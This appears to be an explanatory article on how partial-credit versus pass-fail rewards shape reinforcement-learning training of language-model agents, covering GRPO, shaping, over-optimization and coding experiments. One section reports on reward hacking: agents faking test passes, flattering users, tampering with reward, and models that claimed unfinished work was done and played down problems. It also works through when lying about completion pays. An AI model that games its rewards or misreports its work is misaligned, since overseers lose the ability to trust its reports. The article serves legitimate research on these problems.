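# Partial credit and pass-fail rewards in training AI agents

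## What a reward signal is and how finely it can grade

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text in a huge collection of documents and, usually, to imitate worked examples. A model that runs code, calls tools or searches the web over many steps to reach a goal is an agent.

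The score is the reward, and someone has to decide how finely it grades the agent's work. Suppose a programming agent fixes four bugs out of five. It could get 0 because the job is unfinished, or 0.8 for the four fixes. A grader could also score each fix as it happens. The choice affects how fast the agent improves, and may also affect whether it looks for shortcuts and whether it reports that the fifth bug is still there.

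### One round of training

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, describes the training loop. The training software draws a batch of tasks, and the model attempts each one several times. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. Attempts differ because the model gives each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability, and the software samples one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers therefore call the model a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A verifier, which is a program or model, assigns each rollout a reward. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline, usually the average reward for attempts at the same task, to get the rollout's advantage. It makes tokens slightly more probable if their rollout's advantage is positive and slightly less probable if it is negative. A cap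 typically stops the adjustment once a token's probability has changed by about 20%. The updated model then attempts the next batch.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning's older vocabulary, which comes from games and robots, to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one whole response. The reward is typically zero at every token except the last. The survey sorts the sources of reward into programs that check an answer or run tests, reward models that learn how to score from choices between pairs of responses, and language models that grade directly, called judges.

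The reward can be very simple. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model on 32 questions per step, with 16 rollouts per question. A program checked the final answer or, for coding questions, ran the code against test cases. It also checked that the response followed the required layout, but the reasoning itself was not graded. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

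### Three scales behind one word

Researchers call the fineness of a reward its granularity, but they use the word for several different things. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), for instance, lists tokens, reasoning steps, whole responses and checklist items as kinds of granularity. Reasoning steps are parts of the response, while checklist items are separate criteria for judging the finished response. It helps to ask separately how many levels the score has, when it arrives, and how many verdicts go into it.

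A pass-fail reward has two levels: 1 for full success and 0 for anything less. A pass-rate reward equals the share of a program's tests that it passes, so with ten tests it has eleven levels. Attempts may not spread across those levels, since a program might tend to pass all its tests or none. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the spread during training in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. After excluding groups of attempts that all scored the same, they found that 47.2% of programs passed some but not all of their tests, and 77.5% of groups contained at least three different scores.

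Converting a continuous score to pass-fail discards the differences among passing answers and among failing ones. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the effect on a task where a model draws a box around an object. The continuous score is the area shared by the drawn box and the correct box, divided by the total area they cover together. One model trained on this overlap score, and two others trained on pass-fail versions with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. When evaluated at an overlap threshold of 0.5, all three scored roughly 0.78. At stricter thresholds, the pass-fail models plateaued even with more rollouts, while the model trained on the continuous score kept improving. The models also used different training algorithms, so the gap may not be due to the reward alone, but the mechanism is fairly clear, since a pass-fail reward gives a box that barely meets the threshold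 the same credit as a nearly perfect one.

Rewards also differ in when they arrive. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes rewards given once, at the end of the response, from rewards given at the end of each reasoning step and rewards given at every token. A reward that arrives at many points during an attempt is called dense. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a single reward at the end gives every token in the answer the same advantage, so the sound steps of a failed solution lose probability along with the bad one. With a reward per step, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and all later ones, so an early mistake doesn't count against the steps that follow it. Each step reward may itself be pass-fail, so a dense reward can still be coarse.

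The number of verdicts and the number of reward levels can vary independently. *MT-EditFlow* (2026) trains a model to edit an image over several turns, with a judge assessing each turn. One scoring rule gives a reward of 1 only if every turn succeeds, while another averages the yes-or-no verdicts. Over three turns, both rules use the same three verdicts, but the all-or-nothing rule has two possible reward levels and the average has four. The judge can also grade each turn from 1 to 5, which makes the individual verdicts finer.

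A rubric, a list of written criteria, works the same way. A rubric reward is normally the weighted share of criteria that a judge marks as met, but a developer can also require a near-perfect total and give no reward below it. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that 21 of 6,000 answers received any reward under such a pass-fail rule, and that an answer with a rubric score of 0.92 received zero. Two graded versions of the reward gave some reward to 62.2% of answers.

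| Reward | Levels | When it arrives | Verdicts behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-fail | Two | Usually at the end | One, or several that must all be favorable |
| Pass-rate | Number of tests plus one | At the end | One per test, averaged |
| Rubric | Depends on the criteria and their weights | Usually at the end | One per criterion, weighted and added |
| Dense | Any number, including two per step | At many points along the way | One per step or milestone |

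Partial credit here means any reward between the lowest and the highest for an incomplete or imperfect result. Pass-rate and rubric rewards both give partial credit. A dense reward does so whenever an attempt earns some reward along the way and then fails.

### From scores to advantages

How much the extra levels matter depends on what the algorithm does with them. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is the algorithm behind much of the evidence on this subject. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath*. Earlier practice was to train a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the reward an attempt should expect. GRPO drops that network and compares attempts at the same task with each other:

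A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward of one rollout, and the mean and standard deviation run over all the rollouts in its group.

Take four programs, all attempts at one problem, that pass 0%, 30%, 50% and 80% of their tests. Under pass-fail all four get 0. The mean is 0, every difference from the mean is 0, and the group contributes nothing to the update. Under pass-rate the rewards are 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.4. The differences are −0.4, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Their squares average 0.085, whose square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.29. Dividing gives advantages of about −1.37, −0.34, 0.34 and 1.37. (This is the standard deviation that divides by the number of attempts, four. The version that divides by three would give about ±1.19 and ±0.30.)

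Under this formula, advantages don't depend on the group's absolute quality. Four programs that passed 0%, 3%, 5% and 8% of their tests would get practically the same advantages as the four in the earlier example. Adding the same bonus to every attempt's reward doesn't change the advantages either, so DeepSeek's layout check stops affecting them once all rollouts have the right layout. Rare successes get large advantages. If only one attempt in sixteen passes, its advantage is about 3.87 and each failure's is about −0.26. In the four-program example, the largest advantage goes to a program that is wrong, which is how partial credit can sometimes stall learning.

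Under pass-fail rewards, it is common for every attempt in a group to get the same reward. If the model solves a task with probability p and makes G attempts, the chance that all succeed or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a task it solves one time in ten, this is about 66% with four attempts and 19% with sixteen. Such groups can be more common in real training than average accuracy suggests, because the model almost always fails or almost always solves many of the tasks. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four attempts at grade-school mathematics problems in one training run. Every attempt failed in 54.75% of the groups and succeeded in 14.5%, so the model could learn nothing from about 69% of them. Verma describes a run on hard competition problems in which 70% of steps showed zero reward. The team had already decided to stop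 the run before they realized that the model was learning steadily from the other 30%.

Nie and colleagues show that when pass-fail rewards give a model too little to learn from, much of the problem comes from the baseline. They replaced the group average with a fixed reference, so that every correct answer got +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the rest of the group. With groups of four, accuracy averaged 73.8% over seven runs, against 28.4% with the group average and 25.5% before training. Doubling the group to eight closed most of the gap, with 85.8% for the fixed reference and 81.7% for the group average. So a model can learn from pass-fail rewards even when every answer in the group is wrong, if the algorithm allows it. But pass-fail rewards cannot rank the four programs in the example under any baseline. A fixed reference pushes down the program that passes 80% of its tests exactly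 as hard as the one that passes none.

### When the reward and the goal come apart

All of this assumes that a higher reward means better work. The designers of a coding agent want correct, maintainable software, but the verifier only runs a finite list of tests. The reward used in training is a proxy reward, which stands in for what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the true objective minus the proxy. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal, or that harm it. For example, a coding agent might write a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints stored answers. The policy can learn to do this without representing it as a trick, because the training update favors whatever scored well.

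Enough training against an imperfect proxy can do damage even without an obvious trick. The classic measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI (2022). Asking people to judge every model would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then trained a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

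The gold score rose, peaked and declined, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started. For reinforcement learning the curve fits

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α sets the early gain and β the rate at which it erodes. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1, and training beyond that point makes the model worse by the gold standard. This is over-optimization: the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality stalls or falls. More comparison data for the proxy raised the gold scores and softened the decline. A larger policy gained less from the training but peaked after moving almost the same distance.

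DeepSeek saw the same pattern in a production model. During training of *DeepSeek-R1* against a learned model of helpfulness, the reward rose as performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since worked out how much optimization a given amount of feedback can support. The achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Both studies show that a proxy can support only a limited amount of training. But both used learned reward models as proxies and neither compared partial credit with pass-fail, so they leave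 open whether a finer or a coarser proxy supports more.

### Habits that leave the training tasks

Reward hacking is more worrying because it may change the model's values, which here means only dispositions that training strengthens and that show up outside the training tasks. An agent that learned to hide failing tests and later oversells its work to a customer has such a disposition, regardless of what else is happening inside it.

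The AI developer Anthropic built an early test of this kind of spread. Its training environments progressed from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished, to see whether models would go on to tamper with the reward itself. Wang and colleagues, reviewing later work, conclude that shortcuts can generalize into deception and gaming oversight. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one person's everyday use of AI models, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on unusually difficult work. The models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down problems. The author guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks had rewarded skipping the parts where failure would be obvious and keeping quiet about it.

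If the conjecture is right, it supports the common intuition that partial credit teaches an agent more and also lets it admit failure without losing all its reward. Partial credit can teach more because, as Verma argues, two wrong attempts can be wrong by different amounts. To see the effect on honesty, suppose an agent has finished four of a task's five parts. Under pass-fail, an honest report earns 0 and a false claim of completion earns 1 if the verifier misses it, so lying has the higher expected reward whenever there is any chance of a miss. If the honest report instead earns 0.8 and a caught false claim earns 0, lying has the higher expected reward only when it succeeds more than 80% of the time. This result depends on the caught claim earning 0. If the grader scores the work and ignores the report, an agent caught lying also earns 0.8, and lying again has the higher expected reward.

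One argument for pass-fail rewards is that they leave an agent fewer ways to score without doing the job, since it can collect intermediate rewards while the task stays undone. DeepSeek's preference for rule-based checks is a separate matter, because it concerns the kind of verifier rather than how finely it grades. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends such checks wherever possible because they resist manipulation, and for *DeepSeek-R1* the company refused to use learned reward models on reasoning tasks. But grading by the share of tests passed is just as rule-based as requiring all of them to pass. Wang and colleagues point out that a coarse score can also give full marks to unlike behaviors, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument that reach the same final answer. Pass-fail grading removes the reward for half-finished work, but it still rewards a program that passes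 every test by using stored answers.

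## When credit for partial success changes what a model learns

Agents can be rewarded for progress without being encouraged to leave their tasks unfinished. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed how to add such rewards without changing which behavior scores best. This method, potential-based shaping, determines where training should end up if it runs long enough, but not how long that takes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that credit for mediocre work can delay a model's improvement for an arbitrarily long time, even though excellent work still receives a higher reward.

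### Progress rewards that cancel out

Shaping means adding extra rewards to guide an agent toward its goal. Ng and colleagues attach a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s the agent can be in. A natural choice is a rough estimate of how close that state is to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the bonus is the change in potential, which is negative when the agent moves backward.

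Over a path of T steps, with γ = 1, the bonuses add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. If the designer gives the end state a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every way of doing the task gains or loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best. With discounting, the bonus at step t is multiplied by γ^t, and everything still cancels except γ^T Φ(s_T) and −Φ(s₀). This holds for all policies, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

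Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* give an example of a bonus that lacks this form. An agent moves along a row of four positions. Each move earns −1, except the last one, into the goal, which earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to every move toward the goal. A step forward and a step back now earn (−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1, so the agent can collect reward forever by moving back and forth, much as a simulated bicycle once did by riding in circles. If the designer instead derives the bonuses from potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, the step back also subtracts 3, and the round trip earns −2, the same as without bonuses.

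Ng and colleagues also prove that the form is necessary when the designer knows nothing more about the task. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless, but adding a reward without this form may make a worse policy optimal. Whether such a bonus does serious harm depends on the environment.

The condition on the end state means that potential-based shaping gives no lasting credit for unfinished work. Suppose the potential rises by 0.2 with each bug the programming agent fixes. If the agent stops after fixing four of the five bugs, the potential drops from 0.8 to 0, which cancels the reward it received for the four fixes. With a pass-rate reward of 0.8, by contrast, the agent keeps the reward. Shaping has no effect in the basic form of GRPO, which looks only at each attempt's total reward, because shaping adds the same amount to every attempt at the task. It can only help an algorithm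 that credits individual steps.

Partial credit that the agent keeps can still leave the optimal policies unchanged under some conditions. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes rewarding each segment of a model's reasoning by how much further it gets along a reference solution. If some policy reaches the goal with certainty, the same policies are optimal under these progress rewards as under a reward for the outcome alone.

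Suppose one method solves a task completely 60% of the time and otherwise earns nothing, while a cautious method never finishes but always does enough to earn partial credit of 0.8. The expected rewards are 0.6 and 0 under pass-fail, but 0.6 and 0.8 with partial credit. Partial credit therefore trains the model to stop trying to finish, even when there is no loop or trick to exploit.

A potential can make the best policy hard to find even when it doesn't change which policy is best. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) studied Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the future reward from each action in each state. He proved that adding potential-based bonuses has the same effect as adding the potentials to the starting estimates and then training without bonuses. If the estimates start too low, the learner may take time exponential in the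 number of states and actions to find the goal. Starting too high is safer, at least where actions have predictable results. Language models aren't usually trained by Q-learning, but they have a related problem.

### How a common answer outgrows a better one

GRPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's probabilities directly, in whatever direction raises the expected reward fastest. The policies in question are softmax policies. They give every possible output a score, called a logit, and turn the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. In the simplest case, where changing one output's logit leaves the others alone, Shang and colleagues write the growth of an output's logit as

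growth = probability × advantage

Here the advantage is the reward minus the average reward, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. An output's probability matters because common outputs contribute to the update more often. A mediocre answer that the model gives often can therefore gain more than an excellent answer it almost never gives.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The best earns 1 and has a probability of 0.01, the mediocre one earns 0.8 and has a probability of 0.30, and the bad one earns −1 and has a probability of 0.69. The average reward is 0.01 + 0.24 − 0.69 = −0.44. If the designer scores the mediocre answer −1 as well, the average becomes −0.98.

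| Answer | Growth when the mediocre answer scores 0.8 | Growth when it scores −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144 | 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.0198 |
| Mediocre | 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 | 0.30 × (−0.02) = −0.006 |
| Bad | 0.69 × (−0.56) = −0.386 | 0.69 × (−0.02) = −0.0138 |

When a mediocre answer earns partial credit, its logit grows about 26 times as fast as the best answer's. Without that credit, the mediocre answer's logit shrinks and only the best answer's grows.

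The mediocre answer also keeps growing for a long time, because with these rewards its advantage stays positive until the bad answer is less than one ninth as likely as the best one. In the calculation, the best answer's probability first rises slightly, because the bad answer's probability is dropping so fast, and then falls. By the time the bad answer is down to 1%, the mediocre one has nearly 99% and the best has about 0.24%, a quarter of what it started with. The best answer's logit is then growing at less than a twenty-fifth of its original rate. Almost every attempt gets a reward of 0.8, which is close to the average, so the policy changes very little.

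Researchers knew about the pull before Shang and colleagues. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) recounts how Mei and colleagues identified it in 2020 as a "gravity well" that draws training toward a suboptimal choice and then slows its progress toward the best one. The policy does usually get out in the end. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves, for exact gradients and a separate logit for each action, that after t updates the expected reward is within

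5 / (t × c²)

of the maximum, where c is the lowest probability the best action has had so far. That guarantees convergence, but if c falls to a quarter of its starting value, the guarantee takes 16 times as many updates to reach the same accuracy. What was missing was an account of how low c can go and when.

### What Shang and colleagues prove

Their Theorem 1 compares how long two training runs, starting from the same policy, take to get within a small distance of the maximum true reward. The first run uses the true reward, which scores the mediocre output between the policy's initial average reward and the maximum. The second uses a reward that differs only in scoring the mediocre output as low as the worst outputs. For any length of time T, the run with the true reward takes at least T longer, provided that the best output starts out rare enough.

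The theorem makes several simplifying assumptions:

- There is a single prompt, with a finite set of possible outputs.
- The policy is a linear softmax policy, meaning that each output has a fixed list of numbers, its features, and its logit is a weighted sum of them. Training changes only the weights.
- Training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in tiny steps, with no sampling.
- The outputs' features are orthonormal, which is the case in the table: training on one output does not move another's logit.

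The full version in the appendix also restricts the starting probabilities. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best output must start with a probability below about one in a million, and the bad outputs must start with a combined probability between 4% and 8%. The three-answer example shows the mechanism but is well outside the range that the proof covers.

"Arbitrarily longer" also sounds more dramatic than the bounds behind it. With credit for the mediocre output, the time is at least proportional to p^(−14/13), where p is the best output's initial probability. Without the credit, it is at most proportional to 1/p. The difference between these bounds grows without limit as p shrinks, but their ratio grows only as p^(−1/13), so it doubles only when the best output is initially 8,192 times rarer. The actual slowdown may be much larger, since these are only bounds.

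The simulations are a better guide to ordinary cases than the theorem. Shang and colleagues trained small softmax policies with five outputs, using the same three reward levels. The mediocre output started at a probability of 50% and the best at 5%, 10% or 15%. When the mediocre output earned 0.8, the policy first concentrated on it and stagnated, even though the best output's starting odds were far better than one in a million. The stall lasted longer when the best output was rarer. When the mediocre output earned −1, the policy moved directly to the best output. Replacing exact gradients with sampled ones produced similar trends.

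A designer who looked only at the start of training would probably pick the wrong reward here. In the three-answer example, reward variance starts at about 0.70 with credit for the mediocre answer and 0.04 without it. Higher variance normally means a stronger learning signal, and at first it does here. Shang and colleagues point out that in their theorem, too, the slower reward starts with the higher variance, which then collapses as the policy settles on the mediocre output.

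Assuming exact gradients, however, leaves out the main disadvantage of pass-fail rewards. An exact gradient takes account of the best answer however rare it is, but in real training the model has to produce that answer by chance before it can learn from it. If the answer has a probability of 1%, it appears in only about 8% of groups of eight attempts, and under pass-fail the other groups contribute nothing. Verma recommends partial credit for this reason, comparing a pass-fail reward to a cliff, flat at the top and bottom, and a graded reward to a ramp, where there is always a direction to climb. Shang and colleagues don't refute this, since their proof assumes exact gradients. They object that partial credit may lead the model away from the best answer.

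### When a mediocre answer is a step toward a good one

Whether partial credit changes what a model learns depends on how similar the outputs are. In a real model, training on one answer changes the probability of others, so Shang and colleagues' general formula for an output's logit adds a term for every other output. Each term is the other output's probability times its advantage times the inner product of the two outputs' features. The inner product is positive if the policy represents the two outputs as similar and negative if it represents them as opposed.

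The effect can be much larger than the best answer's own contribution. In the three-answer example, suppose the features of the best and mediocre answers have length 1 and an inner product of 0.5. With credit for the mediocre answer, the best answer's logit grows at 0.0144 + 0.5 × 0.372, or about 0.20. Without the credit, it grows at 0.017, because lowering the mediocre answer's logit partly offsets the best answer's growth. Partial credit therefore makes the best answer's logit grow about 12 times as fast. With an inner product of −0.5, the same credit makes it shrink at about 0.17.

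The formal results go in the same directions:

- **Opposed features.** The stall gets longer. From some starting points the policy never does better than the mediocre output, even though there are settings of its weights that would give the best output almost all the probability.
- **Strongly similar features.** Under certain conditions on the features' lengths, the mediocre output no longer causes a damaging stall. If the similarity is greater still, credit for it can be necessary: without it, the best output never becomes more likely than the mediocre one.

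It is hard to know in advance which case applies. A program that passes nine tests out of ten gets the same pass-rate reward whether it is one edit away from correct or uses a method that can never handle the tenth test.

### Two writing constraints

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on real language models with a task that has one level between failure and success. They took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same two constraints to each, such as starting the response with a verb. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, using GRPO with 96 attempts per prompt. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the response met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

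One pair of constraints required the response to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. The model initially met one of these much more often than the other. It learned only the easier one with partial credit, but could learn both with pass-fail rewards. Another pair required the response to contain exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line. The model initially met these two about equally often, and both types of reward tended to work well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct behaved similarly with other pairs of constraints.

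Once every response in a group meets the easy constraint, the partial-credit rewards are all 0.5 or 1, and GRPO's formula converts these to the same advantages as 0 and 1. Partial credit is then equivalent to pass-fail. Any harm from partial credit must therefore come earlier, while the model is learning the easy constraint and may be meeting the hard one less often, which fits the theory.

Pass-fail's advantage is less clear than it looks, though. According to an appendix, pass-fail taught the model both constraints of the uneven pair in roughly half of the runs and neither in the other half. The outcome varied even with the same random seed, because computation on graphics processors isn't perfectly repeatable. A designer who needs both constraints should still prefer pass-fail, which has an even chance of teaching both, over partial credit, which gets stuck on one. But on average, both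 designs teach about one constraint per run.

The large role of luck is not surprising. Each training step used 1,536 responses to 16 prompts. If one response in 10,000 meets both constraints, a success occurs only about every six or seven steps in a 1,000-step run. Results were more consistent when the initial chance of meeting both constraints was not low.

Partial credit also worked on some pairs despite a large gap in initial difficulty. One pair required every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list, and the model learned both constraints under either reward. Another required the model to start with a verb and to count from 10 to 50, printing only the multiples of 7. Partial credit taught both constraints, while pass-fail failed. The easy constraint, starting with a verb, is the same one the model got stuck on when the other constraint was alphabetical order, so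 the gap in difficulty can't be the whole explanation. A plausible reason is that the multiples of 7 are the same short string every time, which the model can attach to nearly any response, while alphabetical order constrains every word. Shang and colleagues chose their pairs to show representative behaviors, so these experiments don't show how common each outcome is.

A similar problem arises when the designer wants the middle outcome some of the time. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) considers a reward of 1 for success, a smaller amount for a safe fallback, and 0 for an error. Depending on the starting policy and the size of the middle reward, the model could end up always falling back or never learn to fall back. The gradient that could correct the policy shrinks toward zero as the policy approaches either extreme.

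### What a designer can check

A designer can apply Ng and colleagues' condition without running the model. Bonuses should come from a potential, so that undoing progress takes away the reward it earned, and the potential should be the same wherever the task ends. If the agent keeps some credit for unfinished work, the designer has to check whether any achievable policy would finish reliably, because if none would, a safe partial result may become the best policy.

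Passing this check is not enough. In the two-constraint experiment, both rewards have the same optimum, a response that meets both constraints, yet the model got stuck under one of them. Each gradient update changes the policy in the direction that most improves reward right now, which depends on what the model already does often and may not lead to the optimum. Shang and colleagues' condition therefore concerns the model as well as the reward. Before training, the designer should sample some attempts and compare how often they succeed fully and partially. If partial success is much more common, and full success is rare but does occur, pass-fail may be the better choice.

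Another option is to give less partial credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, with the same probabilities as in the three-answer example, the mediocre answer initially grows faster than the best one if it earns more than about 0.06. If the best answer has a probability of 5% instead of 1%, that threshold rises to about 0.28. These figures ignore similarity between answers, but they suggest that half credit for half the work is often far too generous early in training and may become harmless later.

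When full success is too rare to sample, a pass-fail reward gives the model nothing to learn from, and the usual remedy is to change the reward partway through training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a run in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained for 100 steps with credit for each test passed and then switched to pass-fail. It improved faster and more steadily than a model trained on pass-fail from the beginning, even though the starting model occasionally succeeded. By Shang and colleagues' rule of thumb, partial credit might have been inadvisable here, but a short warm-up gives the model little time to settle on mediocre programs. The timing also fits Li and colleagues' finding that, in code, credit per test sped up early learning without raising final performance.

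One way to keep pass-fail rewards throughout is to change the task. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) describes a method that replays the start of an earlier attempt and has the model continue from there, aiming for a 50% success rate. At that rate, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts contain both a success and a failure.

Changing the algorithm can also help. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) weight each update by the output's advantage times its surprisal, a measure of how improbable it was, so that rare good outputs count for more. They prove that, in an idealized setting with separate actions, the time to escape from a bad choice grows only with the logarithm of how outnumbered the best action is. The guarantee fails for some policies whose outputs share parameters, as a language model's do, but in a test with a small neural network the method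 still recovered faster from bad starting points. The stall therefore comes partly from the standard update rule, and a reward that traps one algorithm may work with a different one.

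## Code: counting tests passed versus requiring all of them

Code makes it easy to compare pass-rate and pass-fail rewards, because one run of the tests gives both. A designer can train one copy of a model on the share of tests passed and another on whether every test passed, and keep everything else the same. Li and colleagues did this for short contest problems and found that the pass-rate reward sped up early learning but didn't produce a better model. On larger tasks, where an agent edits an existing codebase, plain pass-rate rewards have done worse than pass-fail rewards, although a more careful way of counting tests has done better.

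### Same tests, two rewards

Li and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters on 3,521 contest-style Python problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench, then evaluated them on 403 newer ones. Training ran for 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem. The researchers trained all three models with GRPO and also trained one with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which subtracts the average reward of the other attempts at a problem from each attempt's reward, without dividing by the spread of the rewards.

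The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. With sixteen tries, a problem counts as solved if at least one program passes every test.

| Model and algorithm | One try, pass-fail | One try, pass-rate | Sixteen tries, pass-fail | Sixteen tries, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
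| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With one try, the two rewards are practically tied, except on Qwen3-4B, where pass-fail leads by 2.2 points. With sixteen tries, pass-fail leads in all four rows, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Two points is only about eight problems, so each row alone is weak evidence, but the four rows agree. A model that had drifted toward common, partly correct approaches, as the theory of stalling predicts, would show this pattern, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

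With GRPO, the DeepSeek model learned faster at first under the pass-rate reward, but the pass-fail run later caught up. With RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the advantage of partly correct programs when fully correct ones are rare.

Partial credit didn't teach the model to solve problems that pass-fail couldn't reach here, which might still have made it worthwhile. After GRPO training, the pass-fail and pass-rate versions of the DeepSeek model agreed on 97% of the training problems. Both solved 2,650 and both failed 774, and they differed on only 97. On the test set, 15 problems were solved only by the pass-fail version and 8 only by the pass-rate version.

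Two refinements also failed to help. The first gave harder tests more weight, estimating difficulty from how often three models passed each test. It scored 40.4 on one try and 55.3 on sixteen. The idea came from MiMo, a model by the electronics company Xiaomi, but Xiaomi hasn't published all the details, so this may not be a fair trial of its reward. The second used the pass-rate reward for the first 256 steps and pass-fail for the remaining 512. It scored 40.6 and 57.8, almost identical to pass-fail throughout. The researchers used the same training settings for every reward, so a pass-rate run with its own settings might do somewhat better.

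### Why more feedback did not help

The pass-rate reward did give the model more to learn from, because most groups of attempts contained several different scores. The researchers therefore looked at which direction those scores pushed the model.

One experiment used an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and 392 problems on which all 16 attempts had failed at least one test. Partial credit should help most on such problems, because a pass-fail reward produces no update. The checkpoint was given one small GRPO update, using only the failed attempts and their pass rates. For each problem, the experiment compared the probability of a correct program from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, before and after the update, and found that it hardly changed.

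A null result like this could mean the probe is too weak to detect anything. To check, Li and colleagues added a rewritten copy of the correct program to each group and gave the copy a reward of 1. The correct program then became noticeably more probable under either type of reward.

Next they applied the update from one failed attempt at a time, for 20 randomly chosen problems. In many groups, some of these updates raised the probability of the correct program and others lowered it, so they mostly canceled out when combined.

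One of their examples shows how this happens. The problem gives a grid of numbers and asks, for each cell, for the product of all the other cells, modulo 12,345. One attempt divided enormous integers and passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another was closer to a correct solution but contained a logic error, and it passed fewer tests. The update made the first program more probable and the second less probable, although only the second was a useful starting point.

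To find out how common this is, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to compare every failed program with the correct one and separate those that needed only a fix from those with a wrong approach. A wrong approach meant a different core algorithm, a method too slow to finish, or a heuristic that happened to suit the tests. Both types appeared in 318 of the 392 problems. In 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best-scoring wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring fixable program. In 225 of all 392 problems (57.4%), at least one wrong approach had a positive advantage while a fixable program had a negative one.

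The 36.5% figure is more reliable than the 57.4% figure. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with other instructions for the judge, and with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the first figure ranged from 28.8% to 37.4%, and the second fell to between 21.5% and 41.9%. Withholding each program's pass rate from the judge alone lowered the second figure to 41.9%.

In the other 63.5% of those problems, the best fixable program scored at least as high as the best wrong approach, so the pass rate carries some information about which program is closer to correct. But it is wrong often enough that the updates largely cancel. The probe follows one particular correct program for one step, so it would miss progress toward a different solution or progress that builds up slowly. Judging by the final scores, there wasn't much of either.

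### A small bonus can have a full-sized effect

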